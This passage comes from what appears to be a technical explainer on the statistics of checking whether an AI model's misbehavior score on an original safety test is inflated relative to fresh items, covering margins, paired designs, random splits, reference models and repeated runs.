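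However, Singh's counts are too low. Singh calls for a two-sided equivalence test with 80% power but uses a multiplier of 0.84, which accounts for failure at only one end of the interval. If the true difference is zero, the chance of passing at both ends is 60%. Reaching 80% requires a multiplier of 1.28, which raises the requirement in the example with rates of 0.5% from 2,460 items to about 3,410.

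### What the Farrington-Manning method changes

The simple formula uses the variance that would apply if both true rates were 0.5%. The cutoff, though, has to protect against a wrong conclusion when the gap equals the margin, and the rates cannot then be equal. The Farrington-Manning method computes the two variances separately:

n = [z_α √(p̃₁(1 − p̃₁) + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (M − δ)²

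The rates with a tilde are the best-fitting pair of rates that differ by exactly *M*. For observed rates of 0.5% and a margin of 0.5 points, they are about 0.35% and 0.85%. This pair implies more variance than two rates of 0.5%, so the number of items needed rises from 2,460 to about 2,790. Miettinen and Nurminen's interval uses the same idea.

The correction is small here but large when the margin is several times the misbehavior rate. With rates of 0.1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, the simple formula gives 490 items per test, which would produce an average of half a failure on each test. The Farrington-Manning method gives about 1,100 items.

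The method still relies on the bell curve. gsDesign's *Binomial two arm trial design and analysis*, a guide to a statistics package, simulated it with small groups and a 10% failure rate. The rate of false conclusions was about 3% instead of the intended 2.5%, and a slightly stricter cutoff fixed it. Julious and Campbell recommend simulation when more than 90% of patients respond. For a 95% response rate, a margin of 5 points and 90% power, their simulation gives 424 patients per group, while their formula gives about 400. A model that misbehaves on 0.5% of items behaves well on 99.5%, which is much more extreme, so simulation matters even more.

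### A margin stated as a ratio

A developer might instead want to show that the fresh rate is less than twice the original rate. The calculation then uses the logarithm of the ratio. If each test is expected to produce λ failures, the standard error of that logarithm is about √(2/λ). For equal true rates and a margin of *R*, the number of failures needed in each test is

λ ≈ 2 × (z_α + z_β)² / (ln R)²

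To rule out a twofold difference in failure rates (a ratio margin of 2), each test needs about 26 failures, or about 5,100 items at a failure rate of 0.5%. A margin of 3 takes about 10 failures per test, and a margin of 1.5 takes about 75. Drug trials also set their sample size by the number of events they need. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability* tested a diabetes drug against a ratio margin of 1.5. The plan required 235 patients with serious adverse events across both groups for 90% power, and the sample size of 2,991 was based on that count.

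If the original rate is 0.5%, a gap of 0.5 points and a doubling both give a fresh rate of 1%. Ruling out a doubling still takes twice as many items, because the developer doesn't know that the original rate is 0.5%. True rates of 0.3% on the original items and 0.6% on the fresh ones would also be a doubling, although they are only 0.3 points apart. The developer must exclude such pairs too, and they are closer to the observed rates.

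The difference becomes much larger when the base rate changes:

| True rate on both tests | Items per test, margin of 0.5 points (Farrington-Manning) | Items per test, ratio margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 25,700 |
| 0.5% | 2,790 | 5,120 |
| 1% | 5,080 | 2,550 |
| 2% | 9,790 | 1,260 |

In the first row, a margin of 0.5 points would allow the failure rate to rise sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the last row, a ratio margin of 2 would allow two extra failures per hundred items. The margin in points limits the added harm, while the ratio margin limits the score's relative error.

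A developer who plans with the wrong base rate may therefore end up with a margin that no longer makes sense. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, warn that the rate under standard care strongly affects whether a trial can show non-inferiority, and advise investigators to plan for a rate that differs from the expected one. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* proposes a "non-inferiority frontier", a curve that fixes in advance the highest acceptable rate in the new group for each possible rate in the old one. One such curve keeps a constant difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates. If its limit on fresh items is 1% for an original rate of 0.5%, the limit is 0.37% for an original rate of 0.1% and 2.9% for an original rate of 2%. Each test needs about 3,600 items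 at any of these rates, so this curve suits a developer who cannot predict the base rate.

### Choosing the margin

The formulas do not determine how much inflation a developer should accept, and many people who claim that two systems are equivalent never specify how much difference they would accept. Singh audited 16 such claims about compressed models and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

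The most direct basis for choosing the margin is expected harm in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare unsafe behavior will occur. Suppose 100,000 conversations a day resemble the test's scenarios, and the developer would accept at most 100 failures a day beyond those the original score predicts. The margin is then 100/100,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If the true failure rate is 0.5% on both tests, ruling out that much inflation takes about 61,500 items in each. Under the EMA draft, the margin in a safety comparison should likewise represent an acceptable increase in risk.

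A decision threshold makes the margin easier to set. If a developer would release the model only if its true misbehavior rate is below 1%, and the original rate is 0.5%, the margin is 0.5 points. The developer could also ignore the original test and use only fresh items to test whether the rate is below 1%, which takes about 2,000 items if the true rate is 0.5%. This shows whether the model is good enough to release, which may be all that matters, but not whether the original score was inflated.

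The third possibility is to start from the improvement that the developer claims. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) takes this approach for drugs. It defines M1 as the whole effect of the existing drug over a placebo, and M2 as the smaller loss that would be clinically acceptable. The guidance makes no recommendations for safety studies, so applying it to misbehavior is an analogy. Suppose fixes reduced the failure rate on the original test, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 2.0 points for the improvement. M1 is 1.0 point, the cautious end of the interval, because inflation of that size could mean that nothing had improved. If at least half of that improvement must be preserved, M2 is 0.5 points.

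This approach has two weaknesses. If the developer wrote the original items because an earlier version had failed them, part of the improvement is regression to the mean. EMA also points out that a large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable. A developer who cut misbehavior from 20% to 0.5% could preserve half the improvement even if the misbehavior rate on fresh items were about 10%.

Drug regulators also object to margins chosen to fit the budget. Under the EMA draft, investigators should acknowledge when no feasible trial could exclude a relevant difference, and not define an "arbitrary achievable margin". A margin borrowed from another setting can be just as arbitrary. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 3 percentage points to test whether a faster way of running language models made them answer more harmful requests. On 889 held-out requests,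 the observed increases were 0.6 to 2.6 points, but only two of three models passed, because the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below the margin. Three points was fairly strict there, since one of the unmodified models answered 46.6% of harmful requests in the main experiment. For a model that misbehaves on 0.5% of items, the same margin would tolerate a sevenfold increase, and the Farrington-Manning formula would give a required sample of only about 170 items.

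The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the fresh results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have met, and calls these numbers exclusion bounds because nobody had chosen them as important beforehand. This is an honest way to report data when no margin was planned. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its margin at 5 points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and also planned to report results for 3 and 7 points. Reporting a stricter and a looser margin lets readers who disagree with the choice see whether it changes the conclusion.

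In medicine, regulators can enforce the burden of proof. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* describes rules under which a new diabetes drug had to keep the upper end of the confidence interval for its relative cardiovascular risk below 1.3. Regulators withheld approval if a study was too small to show this, just as they did if it found harm. Applying the same 1.3 margin to the ratio of misbehavior rates would take about 180 failures in each test, or almost 36,000 items per test at a failure rate of 0.5%.

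### When the original test has few failures or none

A small original test makes inflation hard to rule out, just as it makes inflation hard to detect. Suppose the original test has 500 items, the true failure rate is 0.5% on both tests, and the developer has run enough fresh items to know the fresh rate exactly. To rule out a doubling, the developer must show that the original rate is above 0.25%. That takes at least four failures on the original test, which has only a 24% chance of happening.

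If the original test had no failures, the ratio has no upper limit, so no fresh test can rule out a doubling or an increase by any other factor.

A margin in percentage points still works. The original rate cannot be below zero, so the gap cannot exceed the fresh rate. If the one-sided 95% upper bound on the fresh rate is below 0.5%, the developer has ruled out inflation of 0.5 percentage points. This takes 598 fresh items with no failures, or about 1,260 with two. The larger test is safer because, if the true fresh rate is 0.1%, the model has an 87% chance of at most two failures in 1,260 items but only a 55% chance of none in 598.

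### The probability that inflation is below the margin

A Bayesian analysis is more direct because it gives the probability that the gap is smaller than *M*. Bowyer and colleagues' method draws random pairs of original and fresh rates, and the probability is the share of pairs in which the fresh rate exceeds the original one by less than *M*. With their uniform prior, each rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters *X* + 1 and *n* − *X* + 1, where *X* is the number of failures in *n* items.

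Suppose a model fails one of 500 original items and one of 500 fresh ones, and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The probability that inflation is below the margin is 91% with uniform priors, 93% with Jeffreys priors, and 96% with beta priors with parameters 1 and 199, which have a mean misbehavior rate of 0.5%. If the developer requires 95%, only the third choice of prior meets the requirement. If the model instead fails 12 of 2,500 original items and 12 of 2,500 fresh ones, the probability is above 99% with all three.

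Requiring a 95% probability that inflation is below the margin also doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate. With two 500-item tests and uniform priors again, if the model fails no items on either test, the probability that inflation is below 0.5 points is 96%, so the developer rules out inflation of 0.5 points or more. But if the true failure rates are 0% on the original test and 0.5% on the fresh one, inflation is exactly 0.5 points, and the model still passes every fresh item 8.2% of the time. In each of those cases, the developer wrongly rules out the inflation. The upper bound used above requires 598 clean items because it keeps this error below 5%. The uniform prior requires fewer because it gives the original test an average failure rate of 0.2%, even though the model never failed it, which makes the gap look smaller.

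A Bayesian plan therefore needs the same advance checks as any other. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), an FDA draft from January 2026 accepts success criteria based on such probabilities, but expects sponsors to justify the prior and work out beforehand how the design will perform.

No prior solves the problem of estimating a ratio of failure rates when there are no failures. If two tests of equal size both find none, then under uniform priors the probability that the fresh failure rate is less than twice the original is 67%, whether each test had 500 items or 50,000.

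## Does matching fresh items to original ones help, and how can equal difficulty be checked?

Matching saves items if the model tends to fail an original item and its rewrite together. If results on paired items have a correlation of 0.3, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% takes about 3,350 pairs, compared with 4,670 unrelated items in each test. But close rewrites can hide inflation, and they may still be harder than the originals. To check difficulty, developers can split one pool of items at random before development starts or, if the original test already exists, run a reference model on both tests.

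### Counting the pairs that disagree

In a matched design, each fresh item is a rewrite of one original item. The writer keeps the situation and the temptation to misbehave but changes the names, setting and wording. Suppose the model fails 2 of 500 originals and 8 of their 500 rewrites, and one pair accounts for a failure on each side:

| | Original fails | Original passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
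| Fresh fails | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Fresh passes | 1 | 491 | 492 |
| Total | 2 | 498 | 500 |

The 492 pairs with the same outcome on both sides give no hint about which set the model fails more often. That information comes from the eight discordant pairs, in which it fails one item and passes the other. If the true rates are equal, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the coin-toss reasoning for tests of equal size applies here too. This is McNemar's test. With *b* for the pairs in which only the fresh item fails and *c* for those in which only the original fails, its bell-curve version is

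z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

For a split of seven to one, *z* is 2.12 and the two-sided p-value is 0.034. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.070, and the mid-p version gives 0.039. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports the same three p-values for a study of 21 children. Two had oversensitive airways before a stem cell transplant and eight had them afterwards, and the children whose status changed split seven to one. The test ignores concordant pairs, so a seven-to-one split gives the same p-value with 21 pairs as with 500.

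Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded the 5% cap. The bell-curve version exceeded it in 29% of cases but never went above 5.4%. The exact test averaged only 2%, so it has less power. They recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever reporting the exact test or the "continuity-corrected" bell-curve version. Chandrahas's evaluation library uses those two, switching between them at 25 discordant pairs, so a developer who relies on it will miss some inflation that the mid-p test would detect.

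### An interval for the paired gap

The textbook interval for a paired gap is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The interval has zero width if no pair is discordant, which can happen when failures are rare. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that with 10 to 100 pairs, the 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average. Coverage still fell as low as 40% with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs when at most about 50 were expected to be discordant.

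*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives a better interval. It works like Miettinen and Nurminen's interval for unrelated samples, but computes the standard error for each candidate gap from the best-fitting share of discordant pairs. When the candidate gap is zero, the method reduces to McNemar's test.

The number of pairs that fail on both sides affects both the p-value and the interval, even when the two failure rates stay at 2 and 8 in 500:

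| Both fail | Only fresh fails | Only original fails | Mid-p value | Tango's 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.065 | −0.05 to +2.78 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.039 | +0.12 to +2.69 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.016 | +0.43 to +2.59 |

The first row is almost what unrelated tests would give. A developer therefore has to publish the outcome of each pair, or at least the four counts, because nobody can reconstruct the paired result from two rates. Without item-level results, Chandrahas could make only the less powerful unpaired comparison when reanalyzing published MMLU scores.

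When no pair is discordant, Tango's interval runs from −z²/(n + z²) to +z²/(n + z²), which is ±0.76 percentage points for 500 pairs. Tango simulated sparse data to compare this interval with methods that treat the observed number of discordant pairs as fixed. With 30 pairs, and when one kind of discordant pair could not occur, the intervals from those methods contained the true gap about 35% of the time, compared with 98% for Tango's. Treating that number as fixed is harmless in McNemar's test, which checks only how evenly the discordant pairs split, but an interval for the gap also depends on how common discordant pairs are.

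The method can also rule out inflation above a chosen margin. Tango's example is a trial of two ways to disinfect contact lenses. Both worked for 43 of 44 patients, and only the heat treatment worked for the other. The original analysis concluded that the treatments were equivalent because a significance test gave a p-value of 0.5. Tango rejected that inference and instead tested against a margin of 10 percentage points, which he could just rule out (p = 0.044). Ruling out a margin of 0.5 points with the same test takes 539 pairs, even if both results agree in every pair.

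### How many pairs the correlation saves

Miller gives the relation between paired and unpaired standard errors. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of partners,

SE of the paired gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

Miller's main case is two models answering the same questions. Pairing takes no extra work there because the questions already exist, and the two models' scores are correlated because some questions are harder for both. In a test for score inflation, one model answers both the original and the fresh questions, and someone has to write a fresh match for each original. The same formula applies, but the correlation depends on how well the fresh questions preserve whatever makes the model misbehave on the originals.

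Miller's worked example understates the benefit of pairing. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models with equal variances, which by this formula halves the variance of the difference, but the paper reports a reduction of one third. With the correct variance, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 727 questions instead of the 969 Miller calculated.

For two failure rates, the usual planning formula is Connor's, from 1987, which *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* states as

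n = [z_α/2 √p_d + z_β √(p_d − δ²)]² / δ²

Here δ is the true gap and p_d is the expected share of discordant pairs. Developers seldom know that share in advance, but it follows from the two rates and the correlation:

p_d = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) − 2ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If the failure rate is 0.5% on original items and 1% on fresh ones, with a correlation of 0.3, p_d is 1.07%. Connor's formula gives about 3,350 pairs for 80% power at a two-sided 5% level, 28% fewer than with unrelated items. About 36 of those pairs would be discordant, with only the fresh item failing in 26 and only the original in 10.

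| Correlation | Chance that the rewrite fails if its original failed | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.49% | 4,680 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1.35% | 4,230 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 1.07% | 3,350 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.79% | 2,470 |
| 0.705 | 100% | 0.50% | 1,570 |

The last row is the limit because, even if every failure on an original item recurs on its rewrite, there are twice as many fresh failures, so half of them have no counterpart. In general, the share of discordant pairs is at least the difference between the two rates and at most the share expected if partners were independent (*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*). For rare failures, the highest possible correlation is close to the square root of p₁/p₂, which is about 0.71 for a doubling, 0.58 for a tripling and 0.45 for a fivefold increase.

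Matching can raise power more when outcomes are common, because the paired outcomes can be more strongly correlated. An example on the *power pairedproportions* page of the manual for Stata, a statistics program, compares rates of 53% and 43% in 100 pairs. Power rises from 35% at a correlation of 0.2 to 87% at 0.8. Outcomes with rates of 0.5% and 1% cannot have a correlation of 0.8.

Matching saves nothing unless some items are more likely than others to trigger misbehavior. Miller notes that the random part of one answer is unrelated to the random part of another, so only such differences between items can make results on matched items correlate. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on every item, even an item and its exact copy would have zero correlation. If it fails half the time on 2% of items and never on the rest, the correlation between copies is about 0.5. Developers can estimate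 the highest correlation that matched items could reach by running the original items twice and counting how many failures recur. Running each item several times would average out some of the randomness and raise the correlation.

Matching also does little for a small test. With 500 pairs, true rates of 0.5% and 1%, and a correlation of 0.3, the one-sided exact test has about 13% power, compared with 12% for unrelated items. Only about five discordant pairs are expected. The test can't reach significance with fewer than five, and with exactly five, all must be in the same direction.

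Matching looks more attractive for ruling out inflation. If the true rates are equal, the correlation between original and fresh items can be as high as 1, and the number of items needed falls in proportion to it. With rates of 0.5% on both tests and a margin of 0.5 points, a correlation of 0.3 lowers the requirement from 2,460 items to about 1,720 under the simple formula. However, badly rewritten items also do the most damage when the goal is to rule out inflation.

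### What close rewrites can hide

A model trained to behave well on an original item may treat the rewrite as the same situation and behave well there too. The gap between the two scores then shrinks, even though the model is no safer in new situations. More pairs will not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the smaller gap.

Suppose the model misbehaves on 0.5% of the originals and 1% of independently written items, but half of the inflation carries over to rewrites, so their rate is 0.75%. Detecting the gap between originals and rewrites at a correlation of 0.3 takes about 11,000 pairs, more than twice the 4,670 items needed when items are written independently. If more than about 18% of the inflation carries over, the matched design needs more items than the unmatched one.

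Inflation from selection can carry over completely to matched items. Suppose each of the 20 equally good versions in the earlier example fails every time on its own 1% of items. Faithful rewrites would contain as few of the chosen version's problem items as the originals do. The chosen version would then fail on an average of 0.28% of items in both sets, so the matched comparison would show no inflation, even though the version fails on 1% of unmatched new items.

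Rewrites do reveal some inflation, because a model that has memorized particular prompts will fail more often when the wording changes. Testing on both rewrites and new situations can help show what the model learned. Failure rates of 0.5% on the originals, 0.5% on rewrites and 1% on new situations would suggest that it learned the original situations. If the rate on rewrites were also 1%, that would suggest it learned the original wording. Each comparison needs its own set of thousands of items.

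A looser match avoids most of the leakage. The developer keeps the proportions of each type of misbehavior, set of tools and task length the same in both tests, but has writers invent the fresh situations independently. This keeps the mix of items from differing by accident. The correlation will be much lower than for rewrites, so I would assume it is zero when planning the sample size.

### Splitting one pool at random

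Matching removes random differences between the two sets, but not systematic ones. If the person rewriting the items makes each temptation slightly more obvious, all 3,350 pairs will differ in the same direction, and McNemar's test will detect that difference as readily as it detects inflation.

If the developer writes the whole pool of items first, then randomly assigns each one to the original test or to a set that stays locked away, the two sets can differ in difficulty only by chance. The ordinary confidence interval for the gap in scores already allows for that difference, so a gap too large to be chance must come from something that happened after the assignment. This works even if the pool consists of items that an earlier version failed, because that selection biases both sets equally.

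Some details decide whether the split works:

- Near-copies of a scenario should go to the same side. Otherwise the held-back half contains close rewrites of the original items and can hide inflation in the same way.
- Nobody should train on the held-back items, read transcripts from them or use their scores to choose a version.
- The developer should run both halves on the final version with the same settings and grader. Comparing a new fresh score with an old original score would mix inflation with any change in the testing setup.

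Randomization also works within pairs. A writer produces two versions of each scenario, and a coin toss determines which one developers will see. This keeps any consistent difference between first and second drafts from biasing the comparison, and the analysis can use McNemar's test. However, anything the model learns about the situation in a scenario still applies to both versions.

Developers cannot use the held-back half of the items during development. Detecting a rise in the misbehavior rate from 0.5% to 1% with unrelated items takes a pool of about 9,340, of which 4,670 sit unused until the end. The held-back half is also good for only one comparison, because if developers change the model in response to the result, those items have become part of development. Dividing that half into several sealed batches allows more than one check, but each batch then has less statistical power. The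 split also has to happen before development begins, so this method can't be used on a test that developers have already used for a year.

### Subtracting the gap of a reference model

For an existing test, the developer can run a second model on both sets. If nobody developed this reference model against the original items, any true gap in its results reflects a difference in difficulty. The estimate of inflation is then

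(developed model's fresh rate − its original rate) − (reference model's fresh rate − its original rate)

Economists call this a difference in differences. It assumes that without any inflation, the developed model's gap would have equaled the reference model's.

The subtraction adds noise, because the reference model's two rates are uncertain too. If the two models' failures are unrelated and the reference model's true rates are r₁ and r₂, the squared standard error is

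[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)]/n

If the developed model's rates are 0.5% and 1% on the two tests and the reference model's rate is 1% on both, adding the reference model raises the requirement from 4,670 items per test to about 10,890. Both models answer the same items, as in Miller's main case, so the requirement is lower if they tend to fail on the same ones. A correlation of 0.3 between the models on each test would reduce it to about 7,700.

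The subtraction is nearly useless if the reference model misbehaves much more often than the model being tested. A reference model that fails 20% of items has 16 times the variance of a model that fails 1%, and each test then needs more than 100,000 items. The correlation can't help much, because it can't exceed about 0.2 when the rates are this unequal.

The estimate can also be badly wrong, however many items there are. Suppose the fresh items are harder and raise every model's failure rate by a fifth. The reference model goes from 20% to 24%, a gap of 4 points. The developed model would go from 0.5% to 0.6% without inflation, but with inflation its fresh rate is twice that, 1.2%, a gap of 0.7 points. Subtracting the reference model's gap from the developed model's gives −3.3 points, so a model with a badly inflated score appears to do better on fresh items than expected.

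Comparing ratios handles this case. The developed model's rate rose by a factor of 2.4 and the reference model's by 1.2, and dividing one by the other gives the correct factor of 2. On this scale, a frequently failing reference model is also cheap, because it produces plenty of failures and its ratio is therefore precise:

| Reference model's rate on both tests | Items per test, subtracting gaps | Items per test, dividing ratios |
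|---|---|---|
| No reference model | 4,670 | 4,870 |
| 1% | 10,890 | 8,100 |
| 5% | 34,500 | 5,490 |
| 20% | 105,100 | 5,000 |

These figures assume unrelated failures, 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, with rates of 0.5% and 1% for the developed model.

The low numbers in the last column depend on the assumption that harder items multiply both models' rates by the same factor. This is least believable when the models are very different. A model that fails 20% of items may fail items with crude temptations that the developed model always passes, and it would then be a poor guide to the subtler items that the developed model still fails. The assumption cannot hold at very high rates, since a rate of 60% cannot double. Using a reference model with a rate close to the developed model's makes the assumption more believable but requires more items.

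An earlier version of the released model is a poor choice for checking equal difficulty if developers wrote the original items in response to that version's failures, even though the two share most of their training. The earlier version will then tend to do better on equally hard fresh items because of regression to the mean, so dividing by its ratio would exaggerate the inflation. Another company's model avoids this problem, provided its developers did not train on the original test.

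The developer should report a confidence interval for the tests' relative difficulty, because their difficulty can differ even when the reference model shows no significant gap. With 500 items in each test and a reference model that fails 20% of the items on both, the 95% interval typically runs from about 0.78 to 1.28. If the multiplying assumption holds, harder items could then explain a 25% increase in the developed model's failures, but not all of a fourfold increase.

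## Do repeated runs of the same item count as new evidence?

Repeated runs of an item provide new evidence about that item, but much less about other items of the same kind. Score inflation concerns those other items, so a developer cannot replace thousands of fresh items with repeated runs on a few dozen. In the example below, 5,000 runs on 50 scenarios provide about as much information as single runs on 100 scenarios.

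### Variation between items and between runs

Each item has its own probability of triggering misbehavior on a run. Call it *pᵢ* for item *i*, and let *p* be its average over the pool from which the items come. Two variances matter:

- σ_b² is the variance of *pᵢ* from one item to the next.
- σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same item, which is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averaged over the pool.

They correspond to what Wang calls data noise and prediction noise, and Miller shows how they combine. For *n* items with *m* runs each, the squared standard error of the observed rate is

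SE² = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/n

More runs shrink only the σ_w² term, while more items shrink both.

Suppose one scenario in 50, on average, makes a model fail half the time, and the rest never do. The overall misbehavior rate is then 1%. The variance between scenarios is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049, and the variance between runs of the same scenario averages 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. A developer who runs 50 scenarios 100 times each and treats all 5,000 results as independent gets a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/5,000), or 0.14 percentage points. The correct standard error is √[(0.0049 + 0.005/100)/50], or about 1 percentage point, seven times as large.

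| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error if runs were independent | Correct standard error | Worth this many scenarios run once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.41 points | 1.41 points | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 67 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 92 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.99 | 101 |

Nearly all the remaining error comes from chance variation in how many troublesome scenarios the test includes. A set of 50 has none with probability 0.98^50, or 36%, which gives an observed rate close to 0%. It has one with probability 37% (a rate of about 1%), two with probability 19% (about 2%), and three or more with probability 8% (about 3% or higher). After 100 runs of each scenario, the developer knows well how the model behaves on these 50 but still has only a rough idea of how common troublesome scenarios are.

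Suppose a model always fails on 1% of scenarios and never on the others. If none of the failing scenarios are among the 50 in the test set, all 5,000 runs come out clean. The rule of three, which assumes the runs are independent, would then put the true rate below 0.06%, when it is actually 1%. Because failures might be concentrated in a few scenarios, a bound that holds however they are spread has to count scenarios instead of runs. That bound is 5.8%, the same as if each of the 50 scenarios had been run once.

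Counting repeated runs as new evidence distorts comparisons even more. Suppose a developer draws both an original and a fresh test of 50 scenarios from this pool, so there is no inflation, and runs every scenario 100 times. The two sets contain different numbers of troublesome scenarios 69% of the time, and when they do, a significance test on the runs will nearly always detect a difference. The false alarm rate is therefore about 69% instead of the intended 5%.

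### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between items:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) = σ_b²/[p(1 − p)]

For rare failures, ρ nearly equals the probability that an item that fails one run will also fail the next. In the example, that probability is 50% and ρ is 0.495.

The design effect is the factor by which this correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

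design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = nm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 100 runs per scenario, the design effect is 50, so 5,000 runs give as much information as 100 independent ones. Another run is as informative as another item only if ρ is 0, meaning all items are equally risky. If ρ is 1, the model always does the same thing on a given item, and runs after the first add no information. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the effective sample size can never exceed n/ρ, however many times the developer runs each item.

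Repeated runs of the same item can be very highly correlated in real experiments. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) had seven models fix 36 flawed R scripts, 13 times under each of two formats for the reviewer's comments, which produced 468 pairs of results per model. The design effects for the difference between formats ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. The design effect was 10.3 for the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, making the 468 pairs equivalent to about 45 independent ones. It was 12.4 for the correctness of Qwen3-Coder's edits, making the pairs equivalent to about 38, barely more than the number of scripts. Lamberti had chosen the number of runs as if pairs were independent, and later replaced the run-level tests with comparisons of the averages for the 36 scripts.

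Lamberti measured code edits, where success is common. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured unsafe responses, a closer match for misbehavior. They gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times each and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times each. Google's Gemma 3n gave unsafe responses 0.63% of the time in both experiments, which is about 180 unsafe responses in the five-run experiment. Those responses came from 84 different prompts, compared with the roughly 177 expected if every prompt had been equally risky.

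The extra runs barely moved the estimated rate, but they revealed more of the prompts on which Gemma can fail. In 150 runs, 290 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. Running items many times is therefore useful for finding failures and fixing them. But it also raises the share of items that ever fail, which was 1.5% with five runs and 5.1% with 150. A developer who scored tests by this share, and ran the original items five times and the fresh ones 150 times, would see it more than triple without any inflation. To compare the two tests this way, the developer needs the same number of runs per item in both.

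### Intervals and tests for repeated runs

The simplest correction is to average the runs of each item and treat the *n* averages as the data. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of runs that fail on item *i*, and p̂ the average of those shares. Then

clustered SE = √{Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)²/[n(n − 1)]}

The formula above is a clustered standard error for items with equal numbers of runs. Miller gives a general version, which adds a term to the naive variance for every pair of results from the same cluster. If one of 50 scenarios fails in half of its 100 runs and the others never fail, the formula above correctly gives a standard error of 1 percentage point.

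Like the textbook formula, it gives zero when no item fails. That happens in 36% of the sets in the example, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, about as often as the textbook interval did with 100 items run once.

The coin-toss rule still works for comparing two tests if the developer counts failing items instead of failing runs. Suppose none of 50 original scenarios fails, while one of 50 fresh scenarios fails in 50 of its 100 runs. Fisher's exact test on the runs gives a p-value below 10^−14, because it compares 50 failures in 5,000 runs with none. Under the coin-toss rule, one failing scenario against none gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5, and it would take at least five against none to reach significance.

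The beta-binomial model describes the variation between items directly. It assumes that the items' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The number of failures in *m* runs of one item then has the distribution

P(X = k) = [m!/(k!(m − k)!)] × B(k + a, m − k + b)/B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). Kaur recommends an interval based on this model over a Clopper-Pearson interval on the effective sample size, which is usually not a whole number and only approximates the effect of clustering.

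The beta-binomial also has a weakness, because the average rate and ρ do not determine the chance that every run passes. With the same average rate and ρ as the 50-scenario example, it gives a 7% chance that all 5,000 runs pass, compared with 36% in that example. The beta-binomial assumes more scenarios that fail only occasionally, and 100 runs of each usually expose some of them.

A beta-binomial model fitted to Gemma's five-run results, a 0.63% rate and 84 failing prompts, has a ρ of about 0.48. By that estimate, five runs per prompt gave as much information about the overall rate as about 9,800 independent runs, and 150 runs per prompt gave as much as about 11,800. Thirty times as many runs therefore added only about a fifth more information. But the model predicts about 210 failing prompts in the 150-run experiment, and there were actually 290. Gemma evidently has more prompts with a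 small chance of failure than the fitted beta distribution suggests.

### Claims about these items and claims about their kind

Item variation does not belong in the standard error when a claim is only about the tested items. If a developer wants to know whether a new version fails less often than the last one on a fixed list of scenarios, only the noise between runs matters. The same is true when a developer reruns a selected version to see whether its low score was lucky. The standard error for such claims is √[σ_w²/(nm)]. In the 50-scenario example, this is 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for a claim about scenarios of this kind in general, so the naive figure of 0.14 points is wrong for both.

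An original test and a fresh one contain different items, so a developer who reports a gap in scores between them is making a claim about a kind of item and should also say which kind. Lamberti, for example, generalizes only to R scripts that the study's templates could have generated.

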